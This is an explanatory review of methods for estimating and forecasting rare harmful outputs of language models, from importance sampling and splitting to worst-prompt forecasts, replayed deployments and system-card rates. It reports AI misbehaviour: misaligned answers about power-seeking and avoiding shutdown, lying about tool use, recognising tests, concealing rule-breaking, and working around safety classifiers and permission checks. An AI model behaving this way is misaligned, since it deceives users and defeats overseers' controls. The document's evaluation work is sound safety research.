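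Wu and Hilton still favour research on extrapolation, because searching for a trigger can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code computed from its input), nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Extrapolation might also offer a new way to make models safer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to training it on the bad inputs already found, but training it to lower an extrapolated estimate based on activations could work without anyone having found a bad input.

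The setting differs greatly from a safety evaluation. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers could filter out a single dangerous token. Harm usually depends on a long response or a series of actions.

### Uncorrelated does not mean independent

Quadratic logit decomposition relies on *a* and *b* being independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. For example, suppose the two parts are the horizontal and vertical positions of a random point on a circle of radius 1. They are uncorrelated, and each exceeds 0.8 about 20% of the time. Recombining them as if they were independent would give an estimate of about 4% for both exceeding 0.8, but the true probability is zero.

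Parulekar and Liu found that the method mostly overestimates in practice, especially for the rarest tokens. Their alternative applies multilevel splitting to the activations. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes extreme values more common than a bell curve does, to the observed activation vectors and draw a population from it. Each vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. This score is negative for nearly all ordinary vectors and reaches zero when the model would choose the target token. At each step, the method discards the vectors with the lowest scores, copies the others and moves the copies randomly, rejecting any move that takes a vector's score below the current threshold.

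This gives splitting a score that rises smoothly towards the event, which is rarely available from partial text. But Parulekar and Liu admit that their fitted distribution still treats the rescaled components as independent. It can therefore miss combinations of extreme values that occur together in the real model. It can also reach vectors that no actual text would produce. On hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low because the fitted tails didn't match the real ones.

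Which method is more accurate depends on how errors are weighted. Splitting was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, and it did better at all three model sizes when overestimates and underestimates counted equally on a logarithmic scale. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate. Across the methods, the spread of errors between tokens ranged from a factor of about 4 to a factor of over 1,000, so no single estimate is very reliable.

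### How should anyone score an estimate of one in a billion?

Squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, favours an answer of zero when the true probability is tiny. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, answering zero gives a squared error of 10<sup>−18</sup>, while an estimate of 3 in a billion, only three times too high, gives four times as much. Squared error also gives far more weight to common events than to rare ones. Being 10% wrong about a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds a million times as much error as answering zero for a one-in-a-billion event.

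Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected loss by giving their honest estimate. But estimators of rare events are noisy. In the toxic-story test, every method had a standard deviation larger than the true probability, so a program that always answered zero would have had a lower squared error than any of them.

Wu and Hilton use the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

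$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low therefore gets the same penalty at any level of rarity. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives. Wu and Hilton avoid this by changing each method's estimate, *q*, to *aq*<sup>*c*</sup> + *b*, and they choose the three constants using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator with a real model has no true probabilities to use. Wu and Hilton's scores therefore measure the methods' accuracy after a correction that may be impossible in practice.

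Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero. For each value *t* between the truth and the estimate, the loss multiplies the distance from *t* to the truth by a weight of (*t* + *ε*)<sup>−*α*</sup>, then adds up the results. The evaluator chooses *α* to set how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At *α* = 1.5 they count about equally, and at *α* = 2 the loss is the Itakura-Saito loss, apart from the small shift *ε*. The table shows how four rules score three wrong answers when the truth is 1 in a billion. The last column uses *α* = 1.5 and the *ε* from one of Parulekar and Liu's comparisons.

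| Answer | Squared error, in units of 10<sup>−18</sup> | Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | Itakura-Saito loss | Parulekar and Liu's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite | 30 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Under squared error, an answer ten times too high is 81 times worse than an answer of zero, while the new loss makes zero ten times worse than either of the other answers. The penalty for answering zero depends on *ε*, though. With the same shift, it would be about 3,400 if the truth were 1 in 100,000. The average loss of a method that often answers zero can therefore depend heavily on which tokens are in the test. Choosing *α* also means deciding how heavily to penalise a missed failure, so evaluators should choose it before they compare methods.

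A scoring rule cannot correct for errors in the reference values. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion should come first in about four of Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. Selection makes this worse, because a token must appear at least five times in those runs to be included in the test. Some tokens with a much lower true probability will be included by luck, and correct estimates for them will look too low. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method shows most of its advantage on rare events, where the reference values are least certain.

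### Fine-tuning on failures that are already in hand

Xun and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, ran a firmer test using a billion responses from a more realistic model, the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They sampled 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens to each of 20 real user prompts and looked for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. From these they made 21 tasks with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

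PosteriorBench tests whether a method can build a sampler that produces the behaviour often, but in the same ways as the original model does. It counts how many times the method runs a model while building the sampler, and requires at least 10% of the sampler's responses to show the behaviour. It then compares those responses with the original model's responses that show the behaviour, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. The forward divergence is high when the sampler misses responses the original model would give, and the reverse divergence is high when the sampler gives responses the original model rarely would.

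The simplest training method uses rejection sampling: it runs the original model, keeps only the responses that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes the model on them. None of the earlier training methods beat this, including the one Zhao and colleagues use to learn twist functions, except that one method's reverse divergence at its largest budget was better by less than a standard error. On the rarest tasks, the earlier methods often failed because they found too few examples to learn from.

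Methods that need no training, such as choosing a system prompt or steering the activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning caught up with them after about a million runs and then overtook them. Xun and colleagues also tried mixing the sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, and found that the sampler's behaviour moved closer to the original model's for every method they tried this on.

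One task shows how far the methods are from being useful for estimation. The original model swears about once in 18,000 responses when a user asks what "get sandbagged" means. The best system prompt gave a sampler with a forward divergence of 25. Importance sampling with that sampler would need about 80 billion draws by Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, and naive sampling would need far fewer. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence to 3.1, which implies at most a few hundred draws. But building the fine-tuned sampler took 3.7 million runs, and the same number of ordinary runs would have produced about 200 failures, enough to estimate the rate directly with a standard error of 7%.

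Fine-tuning could still be worthwhile for someone who wants many realistic examples to study, or who can reuse one sampler for several purposes. The results are also weaker evidence against methods that use graded scores. Xun and colleagues give each method only a yes or no for every response, because they reason that most harmful behaviour either happens or doesn't. They leave out the multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo because it needs more than a yes or no. Many judges of harmful text give graded scores, and the benchmark doesn't show whether the multilevel version would have beaten fine-tuning with them.

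Swearing and goblins are also easier targets than most harms. Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours that only a model judge could recognise, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. One was directly encouraging a user's suicide, which the small model did about once in 4,500 responses to the chosen prompt. Every method did worse on these two behaviours than on the main benchmark, partly because divergence adds up over a longer response. The model encouraged suicide in fewer than 10% of responses even when a system prompt explicitly asked it to.

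## Can a small evaluation forecast the worst cases at deployment scale?

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, testing several hundred prompts was usually enough to forecast, within a factor of ten, how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands of similar prompts would be. The forecast is much less reliable when users send kinds of prompts that the test lacked. Importance sampling can measure how often the model fails on a known prompt, but a forecast has to cover prompts that nobody has tried.

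A single pass or fail result shows little about how often a prompt produces a harmful response. Jones and colleagues therefore start from that frequency, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.

### A straight line through the highest scores

They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

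The score rises from −2.6 to 0.4 as *p* rises from one in a million to 50%. It has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 100%. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, the method assumes that for the highest scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where *a* is negative. Each equal step up in score then divides the share of prompts above it by the same factor.

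This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the upper tail is nearly a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel only by analogy. A model's average prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer, and trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. Even a Gumbel limit does not guarantee that the line stays straight over a long range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the tail of a bell curve bends, even though its maxima also tend towards a Gumbel.

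To make a forecast for *n* prompts, the evaluator finds the score *Q*(*n*) that one prompt in *n* exceeds. The share of prompts above that score is 1/*n*, so

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Converting the score back into a probability *p<sub>n</sub>* gives

$$-\ln p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because *a* is negative, −ln *p<sub>n</sub>* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.

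### Three forecasts from one line

Suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 prompts and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller, the forecasts are as follows.

| Prompts at deployment | −ln *p* | Forecast for the worst prompt | Average aggregate risk |
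|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 1.3% to 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 12% to 21% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | 73% to 90% |

The paper prints the formula for *Q*(*n*) with −*b*, but the line before it implies +*b*. This must be a slip, because in the example the minus sign would put the start of the top 1% at a probability of about 99% instead of one in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the correct sign.

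Worst-prompt risk is the largest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts. It varies by chance between deployments, even if the line is exactly right. In the example, the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 0.2%. Worst-prompt risk would be between 0.04% and 4% in 95% of deployments, and above the forecast in 63% of all deployments.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the evaluator starts from the threshold and reads the corresponding share of prompts off the line. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would fail at least 10% of the time, and about one in 2.4 billion would fail at least half the time.

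Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each prompt is run once, so it depends on all the prompts. Jones and colleagues calculate it by simulation, drawing the probabilities for ordinary prompts from the measured values and those for rare prompts from the line. The table gives ranges because the probabilities for the other 99% of prompts could be anywhere below one in a million. With a million prompts, at least one failure is likely, even though the worst prompt would fail only about one time in 15.

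### Dangerous instructions

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the answer from another model. The researchers removed prompts that already contained a key word from the answer, then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which have had only their initial training.

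Running every prompt thousands of times would have taken too much computation. For most forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one exact sentence containing the key fact, which takes a single pass through the model. They randomly split the prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the actual result for the worst prompt in the deployment set.

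The comparison method, called the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its forecasts were wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, while the line's were wrong by 1.7, or a factor of about 50. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator cannot tell in advance whether a forecast is one of the fairly good ones or one of the useless ones.

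Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. A pool of 100,000 prompts has enough for only one such pair of sets, so with 19 questions and four models, the 86% is based on at most 76 forecasts.

The line gave an underestimate 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they expect from an unbiased method. But a perfect forecast of *Q*(*n*) would fall below the true worst prompt 63% of the time, as in the example, so the line leans towards overestimates, the safer kind of error, more than their comparison suggests.

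They also ran a smaller test closer to real harm. They sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key word anywhere. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt at deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. These errors aren't comparable with the earlier 1.7, because with 100 responses the smallest nonzero probability they could measure was 1%.

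In this test, the forecasts "correctly predict when the maximum elicitation probability will exceed 0.5" 75% of the time. According to the paper's appendix, this percentage covers only deployments in which the maximum did exceed 0.5. A method that always predicted a maximum above 0.5 would score 100%, so the figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't give.

### Power-seeking answers

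The second experiment used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular product. They covered 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones of voice. Under each system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being shut down, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies that shape how the agency governs. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model chooses the answer labelled as misaligned, which can be read from its output probabilities.

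According to Anthropic's summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, the worst-prompt forecast had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. These averages include many questions on which the model had already chosen the misaligned answer during the test. The questions that need a forecast are those where no tested system prompt had made that answer more likely than not. On these, the forecast's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

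The table gives the average error of each forecast in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, dangerous sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst prompt, misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line's advantage is greatest for behaviour frequency, because a small error in a rare prompt's score becomes a large error in the estimate of how rare that score is.

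Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one and a better but more expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better choice. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

### How much can ten scores show?

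Ten points are very few for fitting a line. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the most efficient estimate of its slope from the ten highest scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to either 0.5% or 4.4%. The estimated share of prompts that fail at least half the time would change even more, from one in 2.4 billion to either one in 3.7 trillion or one in 61 million. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals and list them as future work.

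Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the line tends to forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds, but the true figure, averaged on a log scale, is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed level, so scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a conference abstract on the same forecasting method, calls overestimation the safety-favourable direction. Schwarzer and Niekum reply that the overestimate isn't a dependable safety margin, because its size changes with the number of scores used, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one explicitly to an accurate forecast.

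The line overshoots if the scores level off among rarer prompts and falls short if they rise faster. A bend too slight to see in ten scores can still cause a large error further along the line. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They argue that reaching billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they tested, and any error in the slope grows with distance.

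The choice of what to measure adds another uncertainty. The probability of one exact sentence understates the risk because it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Using the probability of a key word within that sentence means assuming that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. Searching whole responses for a key word may count harmless text, since one of the 19 key words is "red". The experiments are encouraging because they show that these measures can be forecast, but they don't establish that harm itself can be forecast.

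### Kinds of prompts that the test lacked

A line fitted to common kinds of prompts cannot predict the results of a rare kind that behaves differently. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual jailbreak that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about ten. The forecast can then be far too low, even though the test prompts were a random sample.

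Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. They scored each message by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a line fitted to the 50 highest scores among 250 messages gave a forecast about 60 times too low for another 2,050 messages. They chose this example to show a large error, but it shows that a forecast can be this far off even for a set only about eight times larger.

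An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, and the prompts came from one dataset. Schwarzer and Niekum also wanted to show that models need a new kind of training, so poor forecasts supported their argument. Their experiment is still the main independent test of the method, and its prompts are more varied than those of Jones and colleagues, who had one model write all the prompts for each question from the same instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the experiment on dangerous substances, because that would have meant releasing material that could help people cause harm.

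The forecast can fail more badly if users' prompts come from a different distribution than the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by the usual measures and still differ without limit in their worst cases, because very rare prompts hardly affect those measures. A forecast can therefore fail even when the test prompts resemble real traffic on average.

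Jones and colleagues assume throughout that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest getting representative prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also propose updating the forecast during deployment, so that the developer could treat a rising maximum as a warning before a failure happens.

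### How far rewording moves the risk

Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a large effect in other models as well as Phi-4. The table gives their estimates for two randomly chosen requests. The last column is for the worst of each request's 25 paraphrases.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
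| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

The worst paraphrase also differed between models. For the xenophobia request, the same wording was worst for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but a different one was worst for Llama-3.1-8B. So a list of dangerous wordings found on one model may miss the worst ones for another.

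Some of these shifts may reflect a change in meaning. Angell and colleagues say that the paraphrases generally mean the same as the originals, but in one of their examples, a request for help beating up a neighbour without leaving fingerprints becomes a question about confronting him over parking and avoiding detection. A model could reasonably treat the second version more leniently. But a difference in meaning can't easily explain all of a millionfold change, and many of the paraphrases they print differ from the original by only a few words.

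If wording matters this much, an evaluator who tests only one wording of each request samples the tail poorly, whichever line she fits to the scores. Testing several wordings would give her more high scores to fit.

### Forecasting unseen prompts from measured probabilities

Angell and colleagues used the paraphrases to forecast the risk of prompts outside the test set. They criticise Jones and colleagues for relying on hand-picked sentences, and instead use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most *τ*, the probability that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

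$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They randomly split their 7,725 paraphrases into a test set (30%) and unseen prompts (70%), and the forecasts closely matched the results. If one of the roughly 2,318 test prompts exceeded a threshold of 20%, the formula would give a 35% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts would exceed it too.

This is an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula uses the measured probabilities directly, without fitting a line to them, so it assigns zero probability to any prompt worse than the worst one tested and can't predict a danger that first appears at a larger scale.

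Practically every "unseen" prompt was also a rewording of a request that the evaluator had already measured. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and under a random 30/70 split, the chance that none of them would land in the test set is about 1 in 7,500. Keeping all the paraphrases of some requests out of the test set would show whether the forecast works for new requests. The check also compares one set of importance sampling estimates with another, so if the proposal model missed a type of harmful response, both sets would be too low and would still agree.

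Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the line-fitting method of Jones and colleagues. The forecast would then no longer depend on hand-picked sentences, but it would still rely on a small number of scores and leave out some kinds of prompts.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep sending the same prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts how many harmful requests will still be unanswered after *N* attempts each. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution, so the unanswered share falls roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>. If *α* is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts leaves about a tenth as many requests unanswered.

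Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that standard ways of fitting curves for the chance of at least one success in k attempts predict poorly from small samples. They recommend a beta-binomial model, which treats the number of successes for each request as a binomial count whose probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. The resulting forecast depends on the requests that the language model resists best, whereas the line fitted by Jones and colleagues depends on those it resists worst. The forecast is also pessimistic, because a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success and so implies that enough attempts will overcome every refusal.

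### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line forecasts its failures better. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly divide prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In the password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most test sets of 44 prompts had none while most deployment sets of 891 had at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest probability of leaking the password.

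On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the method that changed the model very little reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The method needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it saves effort mainly for developers who will then make many forecasts from small tests. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters.

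A model can be predictable without being safe. The main version of the training blocks adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed this safeguard and kept the same division of prompts throughout, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a new password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

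## What do replayed conversations and developers' reports show about actual rates?

A developer can estimate how a new model will behave in use by giving it conversations that users had with the old one. OpenAI uses this method and calls it Deployment Simulation. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates measured after release, but it can't measure failures much rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Public evidence about these rarer failures comes mainly from what developers and testers report having caught.

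### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. A model judge with fixed instructions checks these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

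For example, if the judge flagged 20 of 200,000 replayed replies for lying about a web search, the forecast would be 10 per 100,000. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method leaves out harm that develops as a user responds to the model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers using the models through OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content or conversation, such as extremist material, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming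 to have finished a task.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How close were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

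| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. The worst was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

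A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. Its median error was also about 1.5, going by the published rates. The team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast, but the results didn't support it. Simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories.

Simulation did better than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But this comparison favours simulation, because the simple forecast assumes no change and so must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change. Simulation's advantage is that it can predict a change, which the old model's rate can't do. For instance, it predicted that lying about tools would triple.

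Williams and colleagues also tested whether simulation could predict if a rate would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's standard tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the standard tests in 7 (54%).

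The gap comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content. The standard tests found no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change and were marked wrong each time. Simulation was right all three times, but its rates differed by only 0.5 or 0.6 per 100,000, which is one or two replies in a sample of 200,000 to 300,000. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Without the extremism cases, simulation scores nine out of ten and the standard tests score seven.

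All these rates depend on the judge. If it missed half of the lies both before and after release, the forecast would match the result, but both would be half the true rate. False alarms also matter when rates are this low. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000 could account for all the extremist content measured for GPT-5.2.

The rate being predicted also changes while a model is in use. For many categories, the weekly rate varied more during that time than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the product over the same period may explain part of this variation.

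### Why do severe failures fall below the floor?

OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurred at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one on average and none 37% of the time. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, such a failure would have happened about 13,000 times a day.

Severe failures are often much rarer, because few users ask for the most dangerous help and a well-trained model refuses nearly all of them. Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for such help and the model complies with one in 1,000 of these requests. The failure rate is then 1 in 100 million messages, and a developer would have to replay about 300 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance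 of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. The team searched for these with an automated audit, which they assumed would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out new kinds of misalignment only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000. The audit did find calculator hacking in simulated conversations from an earlier release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

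Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to inputs. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't help if a new model's abilities led users to make requests they had never made before.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model imitate the results of each action, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult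 the original session, the code, past results and read-only services. The result is good evidence that typical simulated sessions look realistic, but a severe failure may depend on an unusual detail that the imitation leaves out.

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than specially written ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so the measured rate may be too low. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation.

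### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Only developers can replay their users' recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to make their chats public. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat to predict which of two models misbehaved less gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

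In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories involving tool use and carrying out tasks than for the rest. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

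Sheahan and Carroll say their method can estimate rates down to 0.001%, or one flagged reply in 100,000. But a single flagged reply is weak evidence about a rate, since the exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that could be compared, the order almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations designed to provoke severe misbehaviour. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. They also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as making things up may largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, neither ranking would show much about rare, severe failures.

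### What does a rate in a system card count?

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it and what they found. Some cards now give rates for rare misbehaviour by agents. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in a few cases during Anthropic's internal testing, earlier versions of that model broke rules and then concealed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, gives rates for several ways in which the model got round restrictions to finish a user's task.

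| Behaviour | Model version | Reported rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks after breaking a rule | Earlier versions of Mythos Preview | Under 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Working around safety classifiers | Final and near-final Fable 5.1 | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions |
| Avoiding a faulty security check | Fable 5.1 | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions |
| Starting other agents with permission checks switched off | Fable 5.1 | Under 0.001% | Monitored completions |

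A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session, so the rate per session can be much higher than the rate per completion. A company that lets agents work unattended will care more about the rate per session.

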